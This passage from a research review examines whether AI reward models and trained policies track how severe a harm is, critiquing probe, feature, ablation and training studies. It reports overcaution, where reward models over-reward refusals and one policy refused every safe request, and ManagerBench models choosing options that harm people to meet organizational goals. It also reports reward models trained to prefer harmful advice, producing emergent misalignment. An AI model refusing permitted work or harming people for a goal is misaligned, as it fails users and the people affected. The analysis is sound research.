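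A successful probe therefore shows only that information about severity is present. To show that the score uses it, researchers have to compare directions inside the model with w, or change something inside the model and see whether the score changes. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't read, or the researchers may have trained the probe badly.

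### MRMBench

Huo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRMBench, that tests frozen reward models with linear probes. For harmlessness, they took questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, using about 12,200 to train each probe and 1,000 to test it. The easier version has two classes, harmless and harmful. The harder version has a separate class for minor harm. The table compares some of the reward models with ordinary language models of the same size that nobody had turned into reward models. (One passage in the paper describes these baselines as trained on preference data, but a table caption and the paper's own comparisons treat them as untrained.)

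| Model | Type | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reward model | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | Baseline | 80.4% | 75.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Reward model | 67.3% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Baseline | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| UltraRM-13B | Reward model | 54.5% | 48.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | Baseline | 78.1% | 73.1% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | Reward model | 54.5% | 45.5% |
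| Gemma-2-2B | Baseline | 68.7% | 68.4% |

Reward-model training seems to have made harm easier to read from GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's vectors, by 10 to 12 points. UltraRM-13B scored about 24 points below its baseline, which could mean that training erased the information.

The low figures probably reflect the probes more than the reward models. UltraRM-13B, RM-Gemma-2B and a third reward model all got exactly 54.5% with two classes, as they would if their probes predicted the same class for every response. RM-Gemma-2B's two results also add up to exactly 100%, so its probe may have always predicted "harmful" in one version and always "harmless" in the other. RM-Mistral-7B did 12 points better with three classes than with two. Merging two of the classes would turn its three-class probe into a two-class one, so the vectors must have contained more information than the two-class probe captured. Huo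 and colleagues trained each probe for one pass through the data, or about 95 updates, which may not have been enough for some models.

The high figures don't show much about severity. The harder version merges moderate and severe harm, so it can't test whether a probe can tell them apart. It also tests recognition of minor harm weakly, because only 950 of its 12,260 training examples are minor harms. If the test set has the same mix, a probe that never predicted "minor" could still reach about 92% accuracy. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B's 87.3% is therefore possible without any ability to recognize minor harm. Separate accuracies for the three classes would show whether it has that ability.

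Huo and colleagues also give some evidence that probe results matter in practice. They trained ten reward models, used each to train a policy, and had an LLM judge compare the harmlessness of the policies' responses to XSTest prompts. The reward models' three-class accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policies' win rates. But the reward models' training sets ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and more data could improve both the vectors and the scores, even if the scores didn't use the information that the probe reads.

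### Telltale words

A probe may also succeed by recognizing vocabulary. When Huo and colleagues measured how close a response's vector was to typical vectors from the harmlessness data, the closest responses usually contained more harmful language.

Maruyama and Pace show how well a probe can perform using vocabulary alone. They studied 39 published copies of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, saved by its developers throughout its training. For each copy, they averaged the vectors of harmful prompts and the vectors of harmless ones, and used the direction between the two averages as a probe. The harmful prompts covered seven categories, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations. The researchers measured success by the chance that a random harmful prompt would score higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

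The probes scored about 0.9 even on copies from near the start of training, when the weights were still nearly random. Such a network can't have learned a concept of harm, but different words still produce different vectors in it, so a probe can pick out harmful prompts by a few telltale words.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary and the same meaning. Scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 on the early copies, then gradually rose again on later ones. In another test, they paired harmful prompts from other datasets with harmless versions that kept the sentence structure but replaced the harmful content. Scores on the untrained network were between about 0.5 and 0.7, and mostly rose during training. When the harmless versions also had different phrasing and sentence structure, the early scores went back up, so probes can evidently exploit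 sentence structure as well as words.

The later rise suggests that trained language models represent something about harm beyond vocabulary. But the study covers prompts to a language model, while MRMBench covers responses in reward models. MRMBench's baselines don't resolve the objection because they had already learned which words tend to appear in harmful text.

A better control would run the same probe on word counts and on a copy of each network with random weights. Accuracy above both would have to come from something the network had learned. Wording and severity would also need to vary independently across the test responses. One pair could give the same lethal recipe in blunt and in technical language, and another could give two almost identical recipes, only one of which works. If the probe still ranked these responses by severity, telltale words couldn't explain its success.

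### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Researchers use a probe to look for a label they have chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a model's vectors into many parts, called features, and the researcher then works out what each one represents. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs and applied this method to them, mostly to see which features distinguish preferred from rejected responses.

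The autoencoder takes a vector x from inside the reward model and turns it into a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the largest 64 of the 16,384 numbers in z and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder has to describe each vector with at most 64 features. This tends to produce features that each respond to one recognizable kind of text.

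To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues added up each feature's activity over preferred responses (a⁺) and over rejected ones (a⁻), and calculated

s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

where C stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. They took the features with the largest positive or negative s, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept 32 with the top rating. These are some of them:

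| Feature | Text that activates it |
|---|---|
| 1472 | Harmful, explicit or discriminatory material |
| 8102 | Insults and derogatory language |
| 13679 | Refusals to help with illegal activities |
| 5351 | Personal data and privacy law |
| 12174 | Hacking, malware and data theft |

The features for insults, refusals, and topics such as privacy or hacking closely match the three main surface cues. Feature 1472, ranked first of 16,384, seems closer to tracking harm itself, but its description combines explicit language with the promotion of harm. None of the features above represents the number of people at risk or the likelihood that instructions would work.

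This doesn't show that the reward models lack such a feature. GPT-4o was told to give unsafe content and refusals the same top rating, so features were selected for relevance to safety, regardless of severity. The feature descriptions are also uncertain. By the formula, feature 1472's value of 0.59 means it is more active in preferred responses, which is strange for a feature that marks harmful material. Feature 11702 is listed among the unsafe features as "harmful or unsafe content", but both the human and the GPT-4o explanations describe text about avoiding harm.

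To test whether one of the features affects the score, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of feature 3389 by five. This feature responds to refusals and to text that discourages violence or hate speech. The scores of preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 ordinary chat pairs. This is direct evidence that something close to a refusal cue affects the score, though from only one feature and very few pairs. They also found that reversing the labels of training pairs chosen with the help of these features affected new reward models' safety accuracy much more than their chat accuracy.

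Researchers could use the same method to look for features that track severity. PKU-SafeRLHF, part of the reward models' training data, already has severity labels, so they could check which features become steadily more active from minor to severe harm and then test whether boosting those features lowers the score.

### Switching neurons off

In each of their small reward models, Tanwar and Atanasova found the 10% of neurons with the highest average activity on that model's own kind of training data and set them to zero. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

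| Test | Right response | Harmlessness-only models | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, dangerous | Refusal | −27 | −34 |
| XSTest, harmless | Answer | +27 | −3 |
| RewardBench, offensive requests | Refusal | −27 | −33 |
| RewardBench, dangerous requests | Refusal | −24 | −4 |

In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy fell on prompts where the right response was to refuse and rose by the same amount on prompts where it was to answer. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote harmlessness and suppress helpfulness. A simpler description is that the neurons raise the scores of refusals, whether or not the request is dangerous. Neurons that recognized harm should have improved accuracy on both kinds of prompt.

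General damage to the network could produce the same pattern. These models had almost always scored refusals higher, so if removing a tenth of their most active neurons just made the scores noisier, accuracy would fall towards 50% where refusing was correct and rise towards 50% where complying was correct. Accuracy also moved towards chance on nearly every other task, including tasks unrelated to safety. Tanwar and Atanasova found that removing random neurons had less effect, but removing the most active neurons is probably the most disruptive, whatever they represent.

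The mixed models' results are harder to explain by damage alone. On XSTest, these models lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing on dangerous prompts but only about a fifth of it on harmless ones. Pure noise should have reduced both by a similar share, so the neurons probably supported refusals specifically.

Few neurons seem to work only for harmlessness. The sets of important neurons in the harmlessness-only and helpfulness-only models overlapped by 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered scores on safety tasks by 10 points, while removing those important only for harmlessness lowered them by 1.2 points. The shared group was about twice as large, which can explain only part of that difference. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into a mixed model, the two sources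 usually shifted its safety results in opposite directions. The harm-related part of the score in these models therefore depends heavily on neurons that also contribute to scoring helpfulness.

### ArmoRM's labelled heads

ArmoRM scores qualities such as safety, honesty and readability separately, which seems to offer an easier way to look inside a reward model. It has 19 outputs, or heads, and a small network weights their scores according to the prompt. If the safety head graded severity, users could read severity directly from its output.

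In an informal audit of the heads, the safety head scored the preferred reply higher in only 52% of 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, and only the readability head exceeded 65%. On RewardBench, the safety head was right 85% of the time, with accuracy of 95% on offensive requests and 87% on dangerous ones.

The safety head's poor result on HH-RLHF may be due to the data. The 800 pairs mixed judgements about helpfulness with judgements about harm, and many preferred replies in that dataset are harmful. But on RewardBench's offensive and dangerous requests, a head that detects refusals would score as well as one that detects harm.

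The safety head also responds to things other than safety. Its scores correlated at 0.86 with the honesty head's. On about 200 pairs of responses that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety head scored the more helpful response higher 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the helpfulness head. A low safety score could therefore mean that a response is dangerous, dishonest or just not very helpful.

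Probes on ArmoRM's internal vector predicted with 74% to 92% accuracy whether each of the 19 heads would score above its median. High accuracy was almost inevitable, because each head computes its score directly from that vector with a column of weights. The probes recovered the heads' calculations, so their success doesn't show whether the heads' names are accurate.

### A learned preference for harm

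If a reward model has one internal dimension for all kinds of harm, teaching it to prefer harm on one topic should affect its scores on others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in language models. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, caused bad behaviour on unrelated questions.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested for the effect in two leading open reward models. They further trained each model on 1,000 pairs of either medical or financial advice, with the harmful response marked as preferred. In one pair, about a toddler's first seizure, the sound advice to the parents was to see a doctor that day, and the harmful advice was that there was usually no need to rush.

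Puri and Prakash took care to remove surface cues. The two responses in a pair had similar lengths and a similar amount of hedging. Some of the harmful advice recommended a dangerous action and some discouraged a necessary one, so the models couldn't succeed just by favouring action or caution. The test pairs came from a different language model, so recognizing the style of the model that wrote the training pairs wouldn't help either. As a control, they trained another version on 1,000 pairs in which both responses gave sound medical advice and the politer one was marked as preferred.

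The table gives the results for the reward model built on Llama. The advice questions cover eight fields, including law, sport and relationships, and the open-ended questions include what the model would do as ruler of the world.

| Test | Before | Politeness control | Medical training | Financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response preferred, advice questions | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
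| Harmful response preferred, open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| RewardBench 2 safety, accuracy | 96.3% | not listed | 85.3% | 89.8% |

The preference for harm spread well beyond the training topic. Across the seven fields each model had not trained on, the models preferred the harmful response an average of 86% of the time after medical training and 97% after financial training. The politeness control mostly kept its preference for sound advice, so further training on a narrow topic can't explain the reversal by itself.

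The control is imperfect because its preferred responses were 29% longer than the others, contained more hedging, and had exclamation marks in 41% of pairs. The harmful responses in the advice test also contained more hedging than the sound ones, which may explain some of the control's 9.5%. This effect is far too small to explain 88% or 98%, especially since the harmful training pairs were balanced for length and hedging.

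Puri and Prakash also measured the angles between the internal vectors and w. Unlike an ordinary probe, this shows what the score uses. A smaller angle means a higher score, and an angle over 90° means a negative one. Before the extra training, the average vector was at 77.9° for sound advice and 92.8° for harmful advice. Given the vector lengths they report, these angles give average scores of about 30 and −7. Harmful training reversed the order, leaving the harmful advice just over 1° closer to w. The weights in w barely changed, so the reversal came from changes in the vectors.

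Politeness training cut the difference in angle from 14.9° to 1.2° and sound advice's average lead from 37 points to 3. The advice in the test pairs was as harmful as before, so a score gap can shrink twelvefold for reasons unrelated to severity.

### Is there a general harm dimension?

The spread across topics is good evidence that these reward models represent harmful advice about a fever and harmful advice about a pension in a similar way, and that their scores use this representation. It is weaker evidence that a single dimension covers every kind of harm. If training had reversed such a dimension, accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety section should have fallen below the 25% expected from guessing. It stayed above 85%, so the models still usually scored a refusal above three harmful responses to the same request. Puri and Prakash accept that the models seem to have learned something narrower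 than harmfulness in general.

The results on the open-ended questions support the same conclusion. After financial training, the harmful response won 90% of the time on a question about a husband but only 3% of the time on one about historical figures. Maruyama and Pace found a similar mixture in OLMo, where the directions for their seven categories of harm shared a component but remained distinct. The directions for violence and non-violent crime were close to the general direction, while the one for privacy violations was much further from it.

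The shared dimension may also concern bad advice more than harm. Harmful advice in these pairs is usually also wrong, and Puri and Prakash had no control in which the preferred response was wrong but harmless. After financial training, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on both the factuality and safety sections of RewardBench 2. Learning to prefer unsound advice could explain both drops.

Even a dimension that covered all harms might not track severity. Both the harmful training and the tests of its spread always paired a harmful response with a sound one, so a model could pass by putting all harmful advice at the same point, whether it risked a sore knee or a death. To test for severity, researchers would need harmful responses that differ in severity but have matched wording, and would check whether the more severe ones lie further from w.

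## Training experiments with and without severity labels

Most of the reward models discussed so far learned from labels that record which of two responses is better, or whether a response is safe. If their scores fail to track severity because the labels leave it out, adding severity information to the training should help. Developers have tried this in several ways, but few controlled experiments compare training with and without the information.

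### Margins for strength of preference

One method changes the Bradley–Terry loss so that some pairs need a larger score gap than others. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters marked how much better the preferred response was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The researchers turned each rating into a margin m and subtracted it from the score gap:

L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

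Without a margin, 95% agreement leads to a gap of 2.94 for both the insult and the bomb instructions. If the refusal has to beat the insult by a margin of 1 and the bomb instructions by a margin of 3, the best gaps become about 3.90 and 5.89, assuming the dissenting 5% of labels carry the same margins. The scores now separate the two harms, but the gap for the bomb instructions is only 1.5 times the gap for the insult, because almost three points of each gap still come from agreement.

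Meta's margins recorded how strongly people preferred one response over another, not how severe a harm was, and the published test of the margin covered only the helpfulness reward model. The margin improved that model's accuracy on pairs where one response was clearly better. It also pushed scores towards two extremes, and a larger margin pushed them further. In a harmlessness reward model, this could leave little difference between the scores for mild and grave harms.

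The method never became standard. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists UltraRM as another reward model that used it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale, and most developers who collect graded preferences keep only the record of which response won.

### Rewards for apologies and tone

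Other developers tried to specify harmlessness in more detail, but much of the detail was about the manner of a response. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model judges which of two responses better follows a set of written principles, and the reward model is trained on those judgements. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that over-trained policies became too harsh with users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to hostile prompts. A policy is unlikely to keep repeating a phrase that doesn't raise its reward, so the reward model had probably learned to treat reassurance as a sign of harmlessness. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve.

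At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, put features of manner into the reward deliberately. A language model estimates whether each of about 20 statements is true of a response, such as that it contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, or criticizes the user's morals. The total reward is

reward = helpfulness score + Σ (weight × feature)

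The weights come from ranked sets of four responses. For a request that the model should refuse, each set typically contains a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals, and a response with the disallowed content. The loss penalizes a better response unless it scores at least one point above each worse one, whether the worse one is merely preachy or contains a recipe for a weapon. All disallowed content falls into one bottom class. In the example policy, the hateful content that the model must refuse includes both "American people are so dumb" and a question about how to exterminate all Americans.

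In a side experiment, the researchers set the weights by hand. An ideal response got 1, an acceptable one with stylistic flaws got 1/3, nonsense got −1/3, and disallowed content got −1. Stylistic flaws therefore lowered the weight by 2/3, the same as the difference between nonsense and disallowed content.

In a human evaluation, the policy OpenAI trained with these rewards avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and over-refusal 97% of the time. A policy trained with human safety ratings never produced unsafe content but over-refused about 15% of safe requests. The evaluation counted unsafe responses without grading their severity, so it can't show whether the first policy's few unsafe responses were mild.

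In the first attempt at the human-rated version, the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the reward model's training data, where only a third of the safe requests came with a badly rated refusal. Refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, and the reward model scored a refusal of a safe request almost as high as a helpful answer. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. They replaced one response to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the next policy no longer refused everything. Because a small imbalance in the training data can teach a reward model to favor refusals, this surface cue may well be common in other reward models.

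A newer approach gives developers many more separate weights. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 behaviours that a language model can score, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the trained models more helpful and more harmful. A developer could use such a system to penalize graver harms more heavily. But the starting weights come from a language model's rankings of responses, so they reflect severity only as far as those rankings do.

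### Methods that still use yes-or-no labels

Direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, also has a safety version. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEDPO*, add safety information to the usual preference pairs, and *Suan* (2026) gives the form of that information as a 0 or 1 for each response. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, show that SafeDPO is a special case of a wider family of methods, all of which aim at the reward

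r_safe(x, y) = r(x, y) − C · s(x, y)

Here r measures helpfulness, s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and C is the penalty. An insult and a plan to poison a city receive the same penalty.

Nguyen and colleagues swap the labels of any pair in which raters preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then drop every pair in which both responses are unsafe. They argue that the order of two unsafe responses teaches a perfectly safe policy nothing useful, because it would almost never produce either one. That makes sense if the policy does end up that safe. But a policy that still fails occasionally would benefit from knowing which harms are worse, and the dropped pairs could teach it that.

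### The Configurable Safety Reward Model

The most direct attempt to train a reward model on severity is the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) by Jiang and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Besides a conversation and its last response, the CSRM reads a written policy, which a user can change without retraining the model. A games company's policy might allow blood and dead bodies but forbid severed limbs. The model estimates the probabilities of the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and its reward is

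R = ln(P(safe) / P(unsafe))

The researchers used language models to create the severity information, in four steps:

1. For each category of harm, such as violence, a model lists common subcategories. Where a harmful conversation fits none of them, it proposes a new one.
2. A model sorts the subcategories by repeatedly picking the most severe one left.
3. A model writes a series of guidelines. The first forbids only the most severe subcategory, the second forbids the two most severe, and so on, so each guideline is stricter than the one before.
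4. A statistical test removes pairs of guidelines that don't behave as intended. A classifier applies both to the same conversations, and the stricter guideline has to catch nearly everything that the more lenient one catches. The researchers keep the pair only if they can be 95% confident that this share is above 95%.

The fourth step was necessary because language models often wrote guidelines that forbade too much. Two of the researchers also checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85% had the intended order of strictness.

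The test protects the labels that say which guideline is stricter, but it doesn't check whether the model sorted the harms correctly. Errors in the severity order can therefore reach the training data, although Jiang and colleagues say the test stops them. If the model had put rude gestures above torture, a guideline forbidding both would still catch everything caught by one that forbade only rude gestures, so the pair would pass.

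The test may also remove many comparisons involving the most severe harms. Even with no exceptions, a pair can pass only if at least 59 conversations violate the more lenient guideline. The researchers sampled at most 200 conversations per category from the BeaverTails dataset and 100 from WildGuardMix. A guideline that forbids only the most severe harm would often have too few violations, unless that harm were common or the classifier flagged too many conversations.

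Training combines two losses. The first is an ordinary classification loss, which rewards the model for giving the correct label a high probability. The second uses the ordered guidelines. It shows the model one response under a strict and a lenient version of the policy, and should push the reward down under the strict one:

L = −ln σ(R(lenient) − R(strict) − m)

The formula in the paper swaps "strict" and "lenient", which would train the model to score a response as safer under stricter rules. This is probably a misprint, because the trained model behaves as the text describes. Its average reward for violent responses was −1.38 when the policy forbade violence and 3.62 when the policy allowed it.

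The researchers set the margin m to zero for the main results. On a smaller model, accuracy fell as the margin grew. On CoSApien, a benchmark with custom policies, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.89 with no margin, 0.84 with a margin of 0.5 and 0.76 with a margin of 1. They point out that their test shows which guideline is stricter but not by how much, so a fixed margin can require too large a gap. A margin that grew with severity might work better, but it would need labels for the size of each step.

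### Accuracy with and without the ordered guidelines

Jiang and colleagues tested the CSRM on held-out guideline pairs made from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, and on response pairs from Safe-RLHF. Guessing would be correct for 50% of the pairs. The researchers trained one version with neither the ordered guidelines nor a second addition, which inserts new categories into policies, and another with only the ordered guidelines.

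| Model | BeaverTails guideline pairs | WildGuardMix guideline pairs | Safe-RLHF response pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 65.1% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 64.0% | 58.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.2% |
| CSRM, neither addition | 58.3% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| CSRM, ordered guidelines only | 76.2% | 65.7% | 76.6% |
| CSRM, full | 78.2% | 64.8% | 76.3% |

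Nearly all of the improvement on BeaverTails, from 58.3% to 78.2%, came from the ordered guidelines. This is good evidence that a model can learn an ordering when its training data contain one, but weaker evidence about severity, because both items in a guideline pair contain the same response and therefore the same harm. A model can rank the pair correctly by identifying which guideline forbids more. The training loss has the same limitation. A constant added to a response's reward under every guideline cancels out, as prompt constants do in ordinary pair training, so these pairs alone can't teach the model that one response is worse than another.

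In the Safe-RLHF column, where the responses differ, accuracy rose by ten points after training on the ordered guidelines. This suggests that some of what the model learned from the guidelines carries over to comparing responses. Training also included 83,000 Safe-RLHF pairs, presumably in all three versions, so those pairs alone shouldn't explain the rise. But the test pairs weren't graded for severity, and many may contain one safe and one unsafe response, which a model can tell apart just by detecting harm.

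The score gaps are less encouraging, because larger gaps evidently didn't mean better judgement. On the Safe-RLHF pairs, the version with neither addition chose correctly less often than the full model, but its average gap was larger (1.81 compared with 1.71).

Comparing the CSRM with the other three models in the table doesn't show how far an ordinary preference-trained reward model would fall behind it, because Llama-Guard-3 and ShieldGemma are safety classifiers and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general language model.

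The CSRM's rewards for different categories don't follow severity in any obvious way either. When the policy forbade the content, privacy violations averaged −2.02, violence −1.38 and financial crime −0.70. Nobody graded the severity of these cases, so the privacy violations may have been worse, but it seems more likely that they were easier to recognize. The reward is the log-odds of a label, so it rises and falls with the model's confidence. It also depends heavily on the policy. A violent response gained five points when the policy allowed violence, though it would do the same damage. The model is designed to adapt to different policies, but anyone using the score to measure harm would have to hold the policy fixed.

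Jiang and colleagues then trained policies on the CSRM's reward multiplied by a helpfulness score. These policies had the best combined scores for safety and helpfulness in every setting tested. The evaluation didn't measure how severe the remaining failures were.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI measured this when it changed how it trained its models to handle dangerous requests. The older method taught the model to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the request's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily wording could change the outcome. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly.

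The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead. One model scores its safety s and another its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

A response that follows OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 1. A severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline violations of low severity get something in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model won't answer or a suggestion of something safer. These invented scores show how the formula works:

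| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for a mass poisoning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Working instructions for robbing one house | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| General overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The reward varies with severity near the boundary of what the policy allows but cannot fall below zero, so the mass poisoning and the robbery receive the same reward. It is higher for the slightly unsafe overview than for the bare refusal, which is reasonable for training a helpful assistant but would be strange in a measure of harm. Between two borderline violations with the same safety score, the more useful one receives the higher reward.

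Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completions twice. The controlled comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. The other used o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other ways. A language model graded the harm from each unsafe response as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The grader had no access to OpenAI's content policy.

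In both comparisons, the unsafe responses that remained after safe-completion training were less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons and other biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This share could fall just because a model makes more minor mistakes. But on the broader set of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the researchers also counted harm across all responses, including safe ones, and found the same shift.

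Human reviewers, who also worked without the policy, gave similar results for requests about illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated a third fewer responses from the safe-completion model as clearly unsafe. They rated half as many from GPT-5 Thinking as from o3 that way. They also found the safe-completion models more helpful, so the models weren't just refusing more.

These results make it plausible that a graded reward leads to milder failures, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of grading. Safe-completion training also changed the example answers the models imitated and rewarded them for offering alternatives to the dangerous details. A model that has learned to give a general overview will tend to make smaller mistakes than one that either refuses or answers in full, even if its safety score is always 0 or 1. Training a third model with the safety score rounded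 to 0 or 1 and everything else unchanged would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Why behaviour is indirect evidence about the reward

Behaviour can also mislead about severity for a more general reason. Suppose a policy initially insults people in 2% of its responses and gives bomb instructions in 0.01%. The reward takes three points from each. In standard reinforcement learning, which also penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, the ideal result is

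π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the policy before training, π is the policy afterwards, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. With β = 1, both harms become about 20 times rarer, so insults fall to 0.1% and bomb instructions to 0.0005%. The trained policy commits the graver harm 200 times less often, although its reward made no distinction between the two. It had the same preference before training.

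The change in each probability is therefore more informative than the final behaviour. But measuring this change works only if training gets close to the ideal result, and it can't show how the reward would score responses that the policy never produced. Earlier training also affects how fast a policy responds to a reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that models with different earlier training behaved differently halfway through the same reinforcement learning but similarly by the end.

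### Graver harms in ManagerBench

With that caution, there is evidence that trained policies respond to severity. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in charge of invented organizations and makes them choose between an option that achieves the organization's goal but harms people, for instance by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and a safe option that performs worse. In a control set, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

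All the models avoided harm more often when the harmful option affected 15% of people instead of 5%, with the benefit held fixed. They also avoided it more often in the kinds of scenario that human raters considered more harmful. Topic could explain the second result, since the researchers sorted scenarios by area of work and type of harm. The first result is harder to explain by topic, which stayed the same, though a model might respond to the larger number without grading severity more generally.

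The table shows how often some of the models avoided each kind of harm. Object damage here includes the few cases where a model gave no clear answer. For the last column, the researchers also told the models that they should achieve the goal because nothing else mattered.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Avoided damaging objects | Avoided harming people, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
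| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% | 90% |

Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people more often than any other model tested, but it avoided damaging furniture almost as often. GPT-4o harmed people far more often but distinguished much more sharply between people and objects. A model can therefore score high on harm avoidance by avoiding anything described as damage, much as a reward model can score high on safety by favouring refusals.

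The models were better at judging harm than at choosing between the options. Human raters and the models rated which option was more harmful to people, on a scale where 1 meant the goal-achieving option was much worse and 4 was neutral. For the scenarios with human harm, the human raters averaged 2.1, and the models' averages ranged from 1.1 to 3.0. For the control scenarios, people averaged 4.0 and the models stayed fairly close to neutral. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models recognize harm but give it the wrong priority. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently.

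### The refusal direction

Work on models' internals seems to suggest the opposite. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusals in chat models to a single direction in the models' internal vectors. A later informal analysis tested whether that direction might measure danger, using nine language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. It derived a direction from 15 pairs of opposite phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and measured where 80 short texts fell along it.

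The texts came in sets of four that varied content and grammar separately. One set contained a request for a bomb-making tutorial, the same request about a candle, and a statement of fact about each. Grammar, meaning whether a text was a request or a statement, accounted for 64% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors, while harmful content accounted for 8% on the same measure. Grammar had a significant effect in all nine models, and content in only five. Even a direction built from the differences between harmful and harmless requests, such as the bomb and candle ones, mostly separated requests from statements.

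The analysis also found that the harmless text usually scored higher than the harmful one, and interpreted this as evidence that the direction ranks danger in reverse. This interpretation is harder to accept because the analysis links high values to compliance in one place and to triggering refusals in another. If high values mean compliance, text about a candle should score higher than text about a bomb. The method also differed from that of Arditi and colleagues, who started from harmful and harmless requests, so the result may not apply to the direction they found.

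The two findings are compatible. A model in ManagerBench can use everything it has learned to reason about who will get hurt before it chooses, while the refusal analysis covered one direction chosen for its link to stock phrases. Sensitivity to severity could exist elsewhere in the same model. A reward model built on that model would inherit both the direction and any sensitivity to severity, and its training pairs would determine which one the score uses.

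## What miscalibrated scores mean for weighing moral considerations

If a reward model's scores tracked severity, they could be useful outside training. An AI agent sometimes has to decide whether a useful answer justifies the harm it might do, and people with different moral views will disagree about that. Philosophers have a method for combining such views, but it requires a number for how wrong each option is. Reward models produce a number for any response, so their scores might seem like an obvious choice.

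### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this method. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness, and different moral theories can give the same option different amounts of it. The person deciding has a credence in each theory, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For each option, they multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory and add up the results:

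expected choiceworthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory i × choiceworthiness of A under theory i)

They then choose the option with the highest total.

One argument for the method concerns Susan, who can give a drug to a person, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She is 50% confident that the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Giving the whole drug to either one risks an extreme wrong, while splitting it is certain to be slightly wrong. Splitting seems sensible, but Susan would never choose it if she only asked which option was most likely to be right, so she also has to consider how wrong each option might be.

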